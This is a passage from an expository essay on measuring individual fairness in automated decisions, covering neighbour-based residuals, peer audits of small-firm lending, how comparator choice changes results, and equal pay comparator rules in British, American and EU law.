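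A person's neighbours are everyone within a chosen distance τ of her. Someone at distance d gets the weight exp(−γd²), which is 1 for an identical person and falls as the distance grows. The number γ determines how quickly it falls. Dividing each weight by the total of the person's weights gives shares P(i, j) that add up to 1. The residual of person i is

r(i) = f(i) − Σ P(i, j) × f(j),

and its size, without the sign, measures how inconsistently the model treats her. For example, suppose a borrower has a 50% chance of getting a loan, and three similar borrowers have chances of 70%, 70% and 90%. If the third is less like her and has half the weight of each of the others, the weighted average is 74% and her residual is −24 points.

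In practice, Zhao and Ng count each person as her own neighbour, with a weight of 1, so that the formula works for people without other neighbours. This makes residuals smaller, especially for people with few neighbours. If a woman's only other neighbour is almost identical to her, her residual is half the difference between their outputs.

In their main experiments, Zhao and Ng set τ to 5 and γ to 0.001, so the weights hardly vary, and even a neighbour at the greatest permitted distance has a weight of about 0.975. The weighted average is therefore almost a plain average over everyone within that distance, probably several hundred people for a typical person in the census data.

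### What a small residual guarantees

Local predictive consistency is a weaker requirement than individual fairness. A local form of individual fairness requires a model's outputs for any two people within distance τ of each other to differ by at most c times the distance between them. Zhao and Ng prove that if a model meets this requirement, nobody's residual can exceed cτ.

Since the shares P(i, j) add up to 1, the residual is a weighted average of the differences between the person and each neighbour:

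r(i) = Σ P(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j)).

No neighbour is further away than τ, so each difference is at most cτ in size. The size of an average is never greater than the average of the sizes, so the weighted average of the differences is also at most cτ in size.

The converse fails because differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The table lists some of Zhao and Ng's examples, in which all neighbours have equal weight.

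| Person's output | Neighbours' outputs | Size of residual | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The person in the second row has a residual of 0, although one of two people just like her is certain to be accepted and the other is certain to be rejected. This can't happen with yes-or-no decisions, because nobody can be halfway between acceptance and rejection. The version of consistency that Lahoti and colleagues use avoids this problem for probabilities. It averages the separate differences, so it would give this person an inconsistency of 0.5.

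Small residuals can also add up across a network, but more slowly than small shortfalls. In the earlier chain of eleven people, the ends could be 100 points apart although nobody was more than one point behind her neighbours' average. A limit on residuals also restricts how far people may be ahead of that average, so the steps between neighbours have to shrink again towards the top. If the limit is one point and people don't count as their own neighbours, the largest possible steps are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points, so the ends can be at most 50 points apart.

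If every residual had to be 0, a model would be useless, because by the equality proof it would have to give everyone in a connected similarity graph the same output. Zhao and Ng therefore penalise residuals instead, by training a model to minimise its prediction errors plus λ times the average squared residual.

### How well the penalty works

Zhao and Ng tested the penalty on several data sets, including Adult, the census data on 46,447 people. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy among people who earn more than $50,000 and its accuracy among people who don't. They also counted violations, people whose residual is larger than a given tolerance. One of the methods they compared, SenSeI, trains a model to keep its output stable when a person's data change in ways that shouldn't matter. SenSR is an earlier method of the same kind.

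| Method | Balanced accuracy | Residual above 0.005 | Residual above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 0.767 | 50% | 67% |
| SenSeI | 0.710 | 19% | 48% |
| Penalty on link differences | 0.735 | 18% | 34% |
| Penalty on residuals | 0.737 | 18% | 33% |

For the last two methods, Zhao and Ng chose the value of λ that brought the share of violations at the 0.005 tolerance closest to SenSeI's. At that setting, the residual penalty was clearly more accurate than SenSeI. But the violation count uses the same residuals that the penalty was designed to reduce, while SenSeI was designed for something else. The older link penalty did almost as well as the residual penalty, and the difference of 0.002, on a single split of the data, is too small to mean much. The advantage over SenSeI seems to come from using a similarity graph at all, rather than from comparing people with an average.

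On a data set of salaries, the residual penalty looks better than the link penalty. Even the weakest version of the link penalty that Zhao and Ng tried roughly doubled the typical prediction error, though it reduced the average difference between linked people by 60%. A residual penalty reduced that difference by about a quarter and raised the error by only 6%. Because the reductions were so unequal, a weaker link penalty might have done just as well as the residual penalty. Zhao and Ng don't claim that their method is always better.

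They also checked whether smaller residuals mean that similar people get more similar outputs. On Adult they do, but the differences between people shrink much less than the residuals. With the strongest penalty, the average residual fell by 81%, from 0.075 to 0.014, while the average difference between two linked people's outputs fell by only 25%, from 0.26 to 0.20. The averages aren't fully comparable, because people with many links count for more in the second. But much of the gap probably arises because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the residuals. Anyone who reports residuals should therefore also report the differences between pairs, as Zhao and Ng do.

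### Different measures flag different people

One reason to score each person is to find cases that deserve a second look. Zhao and Ng compared their residuals with the individual scores of Waller and colleagues. The measures hardly agree about individuals, though they mostly agree about models as a whole. On Adult, for example, the strongest residual penalty raised average consistency from 0.893 to 0.947.

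Before any penalty was applied, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.26 on Adult and about −0.04 on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put people in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. An auditor who reviewed the hundred most inconsistently treated people could therefore get a very different list depending on which measure they used.

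Some of the disagreement arises because Waller and colleagues' measure compares yes-or-no predictions, while the residual compares probabilities. One person in the Adult dataset had a predicted probability of 0.9999 and got the same yes-or-no prediction as all five nearest neighbours, which is a perfect score on Waller and colleagues' measure. But the person's residual was among the largest 0.3%, because the average probability among similar people was much lower. The reverse can happen near the boundary between yes and no. If a woman has a probability of 0.49 and her neighbours all have 0.51, she gets the opposite prediction from them although their probabilities are almost the same.

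Zhao and Ng use this second explanation for people with low consistency and small residuals, but it doesn't fit their own example from Adult. That person had a probability of about 0.04, far from the boundary, and the opposite prediction to all five nearest neighbours. Yet the residual was among the smallest in the data. The most likely reason is that nobody else was within the distance limit, which was true of about 1.5% of people in Adult. The residual is then 0 by definition, but consistency still uses the five nearest neighbours, however far away they are. If so, the two measures did not compare this person with the same people.

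### Similar cases as evidence of discrimination

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to be able to point to similar people who did better, not just to an unusual residual. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a failure of individual fairness should always come with evidence of this kind. They adapt existing measures to preserve evidence of harm to individuals, which could help people challenge decisions or make legal claims.

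Inconsistency isn't the same as discrimination, though. Suppose six women and six men apply for a loan with almost identical files, and the lender accepts all the men and rejects all the women. Each applicant gets the same result as five of the other eleven, so everyone has a consistency of 5/11. If the lender had instead accepted three women and three men chosen by lot, everyone's consistency would still be 5/11, because the score doesn't depend on who belongs to which group.

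In situation testing, investigators look for discrimination directly by sending out pairs of testers matched in everything except, say, ethnicity, and checking whether both are offered the same job or flat. Binh Thanh Luong, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini (2011) turned this idea into a calculation on past decisions. For a rejected woman, their method finds the k most similar women and the k most similar men. If the men's acceptance rate exceeds the women's by more than a set amount, the method counts her rejection as evidence of discrimination.

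With k = 5 and a lender that accepts only men, a rejected woman's five nearest women were all rejected and her five nearest men were all accepted, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If the lender draws lots instead, her five nearest women include all three women who were accepted, and two or three of her five nearest men were accepted, so the gap is either zero or 20 points in the women's favour.

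Luck can still produce misleading gaps when k is small. If a lender decided each application by a separate coin toss, a woman would have about a 5% chance of finding that her five nearest men did better than her five nearest women by 60 points or more. Among a thousand rejected women, about 55 would appear to have faced discrimination even though none had. A larger k makes these misleading gaps rarer but includes people who are less similar.

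Discrimination may also have affected the records used for matching. If an employer underpays a woman, matching her with men on the same salary compares her with men who may be less qualified. José Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore proposed *Counterfactual Situation Testing* in 2023, which compares her with men whose files resemble what hers would have been if she were a man. This requires a model of how gender affects salary and everything else in the file, so the result depends on how accurate that model is.

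### An audit of loans to small firms

Fang, Chen and Ansell (2024), in *Peer-induced Fairness*, take a different approach to the same problem. Ho and Su also use the name in their work on bargaining, but Fang and colleagues use it for a method of auditing decisions. They applied the method to a survey of small and medium-sized British firms from 2012 to 2020 to test whether lending decisions put the smallest firms at a disadvantage.

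Their data cover 4,159 firms, of which 3,391 got a bank loan and 768 didn't. They treat the 1,719 micro-firms, which have fewer than ten employees and a turnover below £2 million, as the protected group. The audit has five steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts each firm's chance of getting a loan from 15 features, such as its risk rating, profits and legal form.
2. Calculate how typical each firm's features are of its own size group.
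3. For each micro-firm, find the larger firms whose score for typicality is close to its own. These are its peers.
4. If there are at least 35 peers, draw 30 of them at random and average their predicted chances. Repeat this 100 times.
5. Test whether the micro-firm's own predicted chance differs from the average of these 100 averages.

Fang and colleagues found that 41.5% of the micro-firms they could test had significantly lower chances than their peers, which they call discrimination. Another 56.4% had significantly higher chances, and only 2.5% were treated fairly (the published figures add up to slightly more than 100%). They conclude that the banking environment is seriously inequitable and needs immediate attention.

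The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that banks generally disfavour small firms, because more micro-firms came out ahead of their peers than behind them. This was still true when Fang and colleagues counted only differences of more than a tenth of the micro-firm's own chance, with 32.2% of micro-firms ahead and 26.7% behind.

The share of firms counted as fairly treated is small largely because of the test. A firm counts as fairly treated only if its chance is statistically indistinguishable from its peers' average, and 100 draws of 30 peers each make that average very precise. With a standard test at the 5% level, a firm fails if its chance differs from the average by more than about 4% of the standard deviation of its peers' chances. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a firm fails with a difference of about 0.4 points.

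If the micro-firms' chances had exactly the same bell-shaped distribution as their peers', only about 3% of them would pass, close to the 2.5% that Fang and colleagues found. Most of the larger firms would also fail the same test if they were compared with each other. Drawing the peers 10,000 times instead of 100 would make even fewer firms pass, although the lending would be the same. Fang and colleagues say that a regulator could tolerate slight differences, but they don't allow for them in their headline figures.

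It is also doubtful whether the peers are really similar. Fang and colleagues avoid matching firms feature by feature because close matches on 15 features are rare, and because a firm's size may itself affect its features. They use a single number instead:

for a micro-firm, (probability that a firm with its features is a micro-firm) / (share of micro-firms in the data),

and for a larger firm, the same ratio for larger firms. Very different firms can have the same ratio. More surprisingly, the method matches typical micro-firms with typical larger firms. Micro-firms make up 41% of the data. If a micro-firm's features give it a 60% probability of being a micro-firm, its ratio is about 1.45. A larger firm with the same ratio has features that give it an 85% probability of being a larger firm, and so only a 15% probability of being a micro-firm. As far as the features reveal a firm's size,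 the two are quite unlike each other. Matching the micro-firm with larger firms that also look 60% like micro-firms would make more sense.

Fang and colleagues offer a proof that firms with similar ratios are valid peers. They treat the probabilities of two exact combinations of features and loan outcome as equal because any exact combination is very rare. But one rare combination can be many times as likely as another. The definition of peers only requires the difference between the two probabilities to be small, so if rarity were enough, any two firms would count as peers.

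The audit also tests the researchers' own model rather than any bank's. Fang and colleagues compare their results with the banks' actual decisions and find that 52% of the markedly disadvantaged micro-firms had been refused a loan, compared with 10% of their peers. However, they had fitted the model to the same kinds of decisions, so firms with low predicted chances were bound to have more refusals. The refusals may have had good reasons that the 15 features don't capture, such as how much money a firm asked for.

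When Fang and colleagues randomly removed micro-firms until these firms made up only 11% of the data, about 95% of the remaining results stayed the same. This suggests the method is stable, but it could still be consistently choosing the wrong peers.

The last part of the audit gives advice to micro-firms that were treated fairly but still refused a loan, by comparing them with peers that got one. Three-quarters of these firms had worse risk ratings than their successful peers. But at most 43 firms in the data set counted as fairly treated, and the advice is based only on the ones among them that were refused.

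## Who should count as a neighbour

Fang and colleagues' judgments about small firms depend on which larger firms they chose as peers. Every comparison with neighbours depends on a similar choice, and often no choice is obviously right.

Suppose a bank gives Ann a credit limit of £5,000, and she passes the test if her limit is at least the average of her neighbours' limits. The table describes six other customers. The distances measure how much their files differ from Ann's, so Eve, who has the smallest distance, is the most similar to her.

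| Customer | Connection to Ann | Distance from Ann | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | friend | 7 | £4,000 |
| Cem | friend | 8 | £5,000 |
| Dan | posts his limit online, doesn't know Ann | 9 | £9,000 |
| Eve | friend of Bea, uses another branch | 1 | £7,000 |
| Finn | stranger | 2 | £4,000 |
| Gus | stranger | 6 | £3,000 |

Ann passes or fails depending on which of them count as her neighbours.

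| Who counts | Neighbours | Average | Ann's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Bea, Cem | £4,500 | passes |
| Everyone whose limit she can see | Bea, Cem, Dan | £6,000 | fails |
| Friends and their friends | Bea, Cem, Eve | £5,333 | fails |
| Customers within distance 2 | Eve, Finn | £5,500 | fails |
| Three most similar customers | Eve, Finn, Gus | £4,667 | passes |
| The same three, weighted by similarity | Eve, Finn, Gus | £5,700 | fails |
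| Customers of her branch within distance 2 | Finn | £4,000 | passes |
| Customers within distance 0.5 | nobody | none | passes by default |

### How each choice changes the result

Ann passes the test when it compares her with her friends and fails when it compares her with the customers within distance 2. The first result helps predict whether she will feel wronged, and the second is better evidence of how the bank treats similar cases.

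Dan's limit matters if links can run in one direction, because Ann can then compare herself with him even though he has never heard of her. A network of mutual friendships leaves out people like Dan.

Similarity graphs can also have one-way links. Finn can be one of Ann's three nearest neighbours even if dozens of customers are closer to him than she is. A test based on nearest neighbours may therefore compare an unusual customer with several ordinary ones without comparing any of them with her. If the bank favours her, their scores won't reflect it. A distance threshold avoids this problem because the distance between two people is the same in both directions, so every link runs both ways.

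Widening the radius to two links adds Eve, whose credit limit Ann may never learn. No single radius suits every kind of outcome, because news of a university place probably spreads further than news of a credit limit.

A fixed number of neighbours gives everyone a comparison, but some of those neighbours may not be very similar to the person being compared. Gus is three times as far from Ann as Finn is, and he counts only because the test requires a third person. A distance threshold leaves him out, but it can give one person hundreds of neighbours and another none.

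The choice of threshold can greatly affect the average residual. Zhao and Ng tried five thresholds on the American census data. At the strictest, 5% of all pairs of people counted as similar and 2.9% of people had no neighbours. At the loosest, the figures were 25% and 0.4%. The average residual rose from 0.15 at the strictest threshold to 0.22 at the loosest, while balanced accuracy stayed close to 75%. Zhao and Ng trained a new model for each threshold, so the wider comparisons may not explain the whole increase. Even so, someone who sees only the average residual could think one model is much less consistent than another when the main difference is the threshold.

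In the weighted comparison, each customer's weight is 1 divided by their distance from Ann. Eve therefore has 60% of the total weight, and Ann fails mainly because of her. Weighting makes sense if the distances are reliable, but it lets a single mistake in Eve's file, or an unusual reason for her high limit, decide Ann's result.

Finally, someone has to choose the population the neighbours come from. If the bank compares Ann only with customers of her own branch, Eve drops out of the comparison and Ann passes. Zhao and Ng point out that a person's residual can change when the population changes, even if her own prediction stays the same. They compare the people in their test data with one another. For a single new applicant, they suggest a fixed reference population, which would at least stop her result from depending on who else applied that week.

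### People without neighbours

Ann has no neighbours within distance 0.5, which counts as a pass under Charpentier's convention and under Zhao and Ng's. Zhao and Ng warn that such a pass is not evidence of fairness. Alongside their fairness measures, they report coverage, the share of people with at least one neighbour other than themselves. At their usual threshold, coverage was nearly complete in the census data but only 73% to 75% in a small data set on deaths after heart attacks. They also calculate the share of violations among covered people only. For example, if a quarter of people have no neighbours and 15% of all people have residuals that are too large, the share among people with neighbours is 20%.

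If coverage were not reported, an organisation could easily improve its score by shrinking the distance limit until most people had no neighbours and very few violations could be found.

An overall coverage figure counts a person with one neighbour near the distance limit the same as a person with five hundred close ones. It also doesn't show whether the people without neighbours come mostly from one small group, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories. An auditor should report coverage for each group as well, though this doesn't help anyone who has no neighbours. The auditor could compare such a person with the nearest people available and state how far away they are, or try to establish how the bank would have treated someone similar.

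### When similarity includes past discrimination

Even when people have many neighbours, a comparison can miss unfairness if they are the wrong ones. Suppose an employer pays women £30,000 for work that earns men £34,000, and then gives everyone a bonus of 10% of their salary. If salary counts towards similarity, a woman's neighbours include men on £30,000 in lesser jobs, who get the same £3,000 bonus as she does, so the bonuses look consistent. If similarity depends on the work instead, her neighbours are men who get £3,400, and the comparison shows that her bonus is £400 lower.

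Leaving out sex as a feature doesn't solve this, because the salaries already reflect sex. When Zhao and Ng build their similarity graph, they calculate the average features of each protected group, find the directions in which these averages differ, and remove those directions from the data before measuring distances. If men and women differ on average only in salary, this removes salary from the comparison.

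The procedure removes differences between group averages, whatever their cause. If one group smokes more than another, a life insurer's similarity graph would partly ignore smoking, although smoking affects how long people live. Other traces of discrimination can remain, because the procedure removes only differences between averages. Deciding which differences are legitimate requires knowing how they arose, and the features alone don't provide that information.

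### Choosing a distance so that anything passes

A decision-maker who can choose the features and the distance has far more freedom. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) proves that some choices make individual fairness an empty requirement.

Suppose each person's file contains something unique, such as a fingerprint, and the distance between any two different files is 1. Two people's chances of being accepted can't differ by more than 1, so they can't differ by more than the distance between them. Every decision rule therefore passes, including one that accepts only the manager's cousins. If the distance between any two people is 0 instead, only rules that give everyone the same chance pass.

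Fingerprints are an extreme case, but Räz explains that the problem doesn't depend on them. It depends on how much weight the distance gives to features that set individuals apart. A bank that keeps adding details to its files and counts them all in the distance can make almost any two applicants look different enough to justify different decisions. In a test with a distance threshold, the same tactic would leave people without neighbours, so low coverage would be a warning sign that individual fairness itself doesn't provide.

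Räz also considers basing similarity on what the decision-maker is trying to predict. Two borrowers with the same true chance of repaying would then have to receive the same predictions, whatever else their files contained. The decision-maker would no longer choose which features count, but Räz argues that this requirement may still constrain predictions very little. If files are detailed enough, hardly any two people have exactly the same true chance. Nobody can observe these chances directly, either.

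Even when someone else sets the distance, a decision-maker can manipulate the scores. One of Räz's methods, called folding, reverses the scores within some range and shifts the scores above it down. For example, an employer could fold the scores between 0.5 and 0.6 as follows:

| Original score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

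No two scores are further apart than before, so the new scores still satisfy individual fairness if the old ones did. But a candidate who originally scored 0.60 now ranks below one who scored 0.50. If many members of a minority had scores close to 0.60, the change would hurt that minority in particular.

This manipulation works only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and an auditor with the original scores could detect it by checking whether their order has changed. Merging the scores in a range without reversing their order is harder to detect. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with measures that compare groups and, in some contexts, requiring decision-makers to preserve the order of scores.

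### When most similarities are unknown

An honest auditor may have the opposite problem of knowing too little about who is similar. Experts might agree on a few thousand pairs of similar people in a network that has millions of possible pairs. FairExpand, the method that Salganik and colleagues published in December 2025, tries to infer the rest:

1. Train a model to make accurate predictions, with a penalty for different outputs within the pairs known to be similar.
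2. Use these outputs to estimate which other pairs are likely to be similar. The method treats a pair that nobody has assessed as unknown, not as dissimilar.
3. Add the likeliest pairs to the known ones, along with some pairs chosen at random.
4. Repeat these steps with the larger set of pairs.

A fifth of the added pairs are random, because the method otherwise tends to find new pairs only among people who already belong to a known pair. With the random pairs included, more than 40% of the people in the final similarity graph were new to it.

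Salganik and colleagues tested the method on six networks, with 15 rounds each. The table shows the results for Coauthor, a network of 18,333 researchers in which the model predicts each person's field. F1 measures accuracy and has a maximum of 1. Bias is the sum of the squared differences between people's outputs, giving more weight to pairs that are more similar.

| Method | F1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
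| No fairness penalty | 0.92 | 32,624 |
| Penalty on known pairs only | 0.88 | 8,021 |
| Expansion without random pairs | 0.82 | 5,141 |
| FairExpand | 0.78 | 2,780 |

Using only the known pairs removed about three-quarters of the bias and lowered F1 by four points. FairExpand removed 91% of the bias but lowered F1 by fourteen points. On three smaller citation networks, it lowered F1 by at most one point but reduced bias by only 27% to 32%.

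Salganik and colleagues judge these trade-offs with a balance score that weights the accuracy a method preserves at 70% and the bias it removes at 30%. They report that FairExpand has the best score on five of the six networks. On Coauthor, they give it 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the penalty on known pairs. But applying their formula to the averages in the table gives FairExpand 0.87 and the penalty 0.90. The order also reverses on Amazon and Cora. Averaging the score over separate runs could produce small differences, but probably not one this large, so the claim that FairExpand strikes the best balance is doubtful.

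The method also penalises differences between the outputs of randomly paired people as if those people were alike, which they usually aren't. Part of the fall in bias may therefore come from making everyone's outputs more alike.

The experiments also don't test whether the method can recover real experts' judgements. Salganik and colleagues simulated the experts by calculating similarity from people's features and revealing a sample of the most similar pairs. Real experts might disagree with each other or rely on information missing from the data.

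### Ties that change after the decision

A complete and accurate acquaintance graph can still give a misleading result if it is recorded after the decision, because people make new friends and lose old ones. Suppose someone maps the friendships of the seven college applicants a year later. B, C and F have become close because they attend the same college. A has lost touch with B and C, and E has lost touch with F. None of the four rejected applicants now has an accepted friend, so everyone has a fairness perception of 1, even though A and E felt wronged at the time of the decision.

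A decision can create the network that makes it look fair. An auditor can avoid this by recording friendships before the decision, but earlier decisions may have shaped those friendships too. For instance, a school that separates children by ability influences who their friends are when they apply to college.

People may also drop friends because a comparison hurts. A could raise her score to 1 by no longer speaking to B and C. In Nishi and colleagues' study, participants had fewer neighbours when they could see each other's wealth, though the data don't show why. Charpentier treats the network as fixed and leaves how ties form to future research.

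### Hiding outcomes and keeping people apart

A decision-maker can also influence what people see. Masrour and colleagues warn that someone could exploit their measure to convince people that biased decisions are fair. They don't describe how, but their formula suggests two ways. An employer could forbid staff to reveal their pay, or could put highly paid and badly paid staff in different buildings. Either would raise the number of people who feel fairly treated without changing anyone's pay.

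In a 2025 paper, Charpentier treats changing perceptions as a policy option and suggests encouraging more varied contacts or publishing comparative statistics "to reduce perceived discrimination without altering global allocations". This is reasonable if the decisions are fair and people have a distorted view of them. But an organisation whose decisions are unfair could use the same advice to manage complaints.

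The suggested policies could also have the opposite effect under Charpentier's own measure. If the college announces that it accepted three of seven applicants and people compare themselves with that figure, all four rejected applicants feel wronged instead of two. Publishing the rates for each group would help people see whether the groups fared equally, but it wouldn't make rejected applicants more content.

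Widening the radius for counting neighbours, as Masrour and colleagues propose, helps an auditor who has the full list of decisions, but not an employee who has to discover unequal pay herself. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (2020) notes that some employment contracts require secrecy about pay and that a growing number of governments forbid this. It also reports advocates' argument that unequal pay between men and women persists partly because it is hidden.

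### The comparator in British equal pay law

Judges have had to decide for decades who counts as a neighbour, because a claim of unequal treatment usually requires comparing the claimant with someone else. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a person claiming equal pay names a comparator of the opposite sex. The comparator must do equal work and must normally work for the same employer or an associated one. Equal work can be broadly similar work, work that a job evaluation has rated as equivalent, or different work of equal value.

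The claimant chooses the comparator, and one better-paid man is enough. The test is therefore closer to requiring that she envy no neighbour than to requiring that her pay match her neighbours' average. Here, neighbours are linked by similar work instead of friendship. The employer can still defend the difference by showing a genuine reason for it that is unrelated to sex, such as longer service.

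Several cases have depended on the choices in Ann's example. In *Pickstone v Freemans* (1988), a female warehouse worker compared herself with a man who did a different job for more pay. Her employer objected that a man in her own job earned the same wage as she did. The House of Lords let her claim proceed, because otherwise an employer could block such claims by hiring a single man at the lower rate. In *Macarthys v Smith* (1980), the European Court of Justice allowed a woman earning £50 a week to compare herself with her male predecessor, who had earned £60, so the reference population could include past employees.

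In *Asda v Brierley* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed about 35,000 shop workers, most of them women, to compare themselves with the mostly male workers at the company's distribution depots. The two groups worked at separate sites. The court decided only whether the comparison was permissible, not whether the jobs were of equal value.

An equal pay claim can still fail when the workers being compared have different employers. In *Allonby v Accrington and Rossendale College* (2004), a college had ended its part-time lecturers' contracts and taken them back through an agency. One of them wanted to compare her pay with that of a man the college still employed directly. The European Court of Justice rejected the comparison because no single body was responsible for both workers' pay. Since 2024, the Equality Act has expressly allowed comparisons across employers where one body is responsible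 for both workers' terms and could make those terms equal.

### "Similarly situated" employees in the United States

In American discrimination cases, an employee often tries to show that her employer treated her worse than a "similarly situated" colleague of another race or sex. Courts differ on how similar the colleague must be. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia required similarity "in all material respects". That usually means the two employees behaved in much the same way, worked under the same supervisor and rules, and had similar records.

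Jacqueline Lewis, a Black police detective, lost her job after her doctor advised against exposing her to pepper spray and Tasers. She compared herself with two white male officers who got more time to deal with the problem after failing fitness tests. The court held that the officers weren't similar enough to her, partly because their cases involved different conditions and policies from hers.

The more ways colleagues must match the employee, the fewer can serve as comparators, so a strict standard works like a small distance threshold. An employee without a comparator may lose for that reason alone, and the employer then passes by default. But courts also accept other evidence. In a second ruling in 2019, the same court let Lewis's claim go ahead because of the wider circumstances of her dismissal.

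The Equal Pay Act of 1963 compares men's and women's pay in jobs that require equal skill, effort and responsibility under similar working conditions. *Screening and Information-Sharing Externalities* (2020) describes how some employers have defended unequal pay by arguing that the better-paid worker negotiated differently. Courts have accepted some versions of this defence. If negotiation counts as a relevant difference, two people who do identical work may no longer be neighbours in a pay comparison. The paper questions how well a law that allows this defence can eliminate discrimination.

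### Categories of workers in the European Union

The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 gives workers a group to compare themselves with. An employer must put workers who do the same work or work of equal value in the same category, using objective criteria such as skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. A worker can then ask for the average pay of the women and of the men in her category, so she doesn't need to know any colleague's salary. Her employer may not forbid her to disclose her own.

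The choice of categories matters because larger employers must also report the pay gap within each one. Suppose a warehouse pays ten packers £13 an hour and ten loaders £15. Eight of the packers and two of the loaders are women, and the rest are men. If packing and loading are work of equal value, all twenty workers belong in one category. The women's average is then £13.40 and the men's is £14.60, a gap of about 8%. If the employer treats them as two categories, the gap in each is zero. The Directive requires employers to review a gap of at least 5% jointly with workers' representatives, unless they can justify it or correct it within six months. An employer therefore has a reason to draw the categories narrowly, although the Directive forbids arbitrary grouping.

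Under other provisions, employers may not ask applicants about their previous pay, which makes it harder for past discrimination to affect their pay in a new job. In court, workers can compare themselves with people who worked for the same employer at another time, or with people at another employer if a single source sets pay at both. If no real comparator exists, they can use a hypothetical one or other evidence, so a worker without neighbours doesn't automatically lose.

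Member states had to put these rules into national law by 7 June 2026, according to Human Resources Online's *The EU Pay Transparency Directive*. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* reported in September that only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so. Belgium, Estonia and Poland had adopted part of the rules, and another 13 countries were working on legislation.

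Spain followed with a decree that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Littler, in *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, still described Spain as days away from finishing, probably because the lower house of parliament has to approve such decrees.

The delay matters most to workers at private firms, who generally can't enforce a directive against their employer until it is part of national law. They can already claim equal pay under the EU treaties, but in many countries they still have to find out for themselves what their colleagues earn.

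## When a neighbour's better outcome is a ground for complaint

Finding out that a colleague earns more doesn't by itself give a worker a ground for complaint. She also needs an argument, which usually runs like this:

1. My neighbour and I are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.
2. The same decision-maker treated my neighbour better.
3. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike.
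4. So I have a complaint.

Applicant A could use the same argument about her friends B and C, whom the college accepted. The college could reject any of the three premises, or accept them all and deny that the conclusion follows.

### Are the two cases alike?

Unlike an acquaintance link, a similarity link can establish the first premise, but only if it is based on the right features. Choosing those features requires a moral judgement.

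Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, compares two universities whose admissions software uses race. At one, the software has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. This helps it predict success, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 points and a white applicant with 1400 count as similar. Each university treats similar applicants similarly under some measure of distance between them, so that condition can't show which of the two is fair.

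Fleisher also doubts that a number can always express how alike two people are. Two applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and the same test score of 1300, but Bridget has done charity work and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which improves her application, but the committee still can't decide. Numbers can't measure how far each application is from the ideal in this case, because Bridget's number would have to equal both of Claire's, and Claire's second number must be smaller than her first.

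This is a good argument against a distance that also ranks people, but individual fairness doesn't require a ranking. It only limits how much two people's chances may differ, so a college could place Bridget and Claire at a distance from each other without deciding which of them is better. The college would still have to choose that distance, and there may be no right answer. The first premise is therefore safest when two files are nearly identical.

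### Did the same decision-maker treat the neighbour better?

A complaint of injustice needs an agent who can be held responsible for the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, a talented person whose life is cut short by cancer suffers an injustice only in a metaphorical sense, because no agent brought it about. A neighbour's lottery win is similar. The agent needn't have intended the result. An official can act unjustly through negligence, and a state may be responsible for rules it could change. Philosophers disagree about harms that arise when everyone acts within accepted rules. Iris Marion Young counted some of these as injustices, while David Estlund objects that a grievance makes sense only against a culpable agent.

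B's better outcome is also ambiguous. The college may have treated B correctly and given A less than she deserved, or treated A correctly and given B more than B deserved. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases in decisions about job applicants' résumés. Most of the unfairness it finds is discrimination against Black applicants, particularly in certain occupations, while favouritism towards white applicants is comparatively mild. Serious violations of the method's assumptions could change these results substantially.

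The difference affects what the decision-maker owes. If A got less than she deserved, the college should correct its decision about her. If B got an undeserved favour, the college could satisfy A only by repeating its mistake or taking B's place away.

### Why treat like cases alike?

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the third premise is empty. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the premise must be about people who are alike in the respects that matter morally. Identifying those respects requires a rule about who should get what, and someone who has that rule no longer needs the comparison. For example, if a college's rule is to admit everyone with a mark above 80, rejecting A, who has 85, breaks the rule whether or not B applied.

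Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, replies that rules are just as empty by this standard. The US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but the word "speech" doesn't settle whether people may hang the governor in effigy. A court has to ask whether this is more like criticising the governor in public or more like hanging the governor, so it has to compare cases to find out what the rule covers. Burton concludes that Westen's method proves too much, because if relying on outside judgements made equality useless, it would make rules useless too.

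Even if Westen is right, comparison is also useful because applicants rarely know the rule a college follows. If A is rejected and learns that B got in with the same marks, she can infer that the college either broke its rule or used a criterion other than marks, and she can ask which.

A stronger version of the premise, which isn't empty, holds that the way someone treated one person is in itself a reason to treat an identical person the same way. Peters (2000), in *Outcomes, Reasons, and Equality*, tests it on two children who are equally entitled to dessert. A parent gives Emily chocolate cake and then decides that this was a mistake, because cake is bad for her. When Andy asks for cake, the parent might give him some to keep the peace or to seem fair. Peters accepts these reasons, but they depend on consequences. To remove them, Peters imagines that Emily has gone out before Andy comes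 home, and that neither will ever know what the other ate. Peters then asks whether there is still some reason to give Andy cake.

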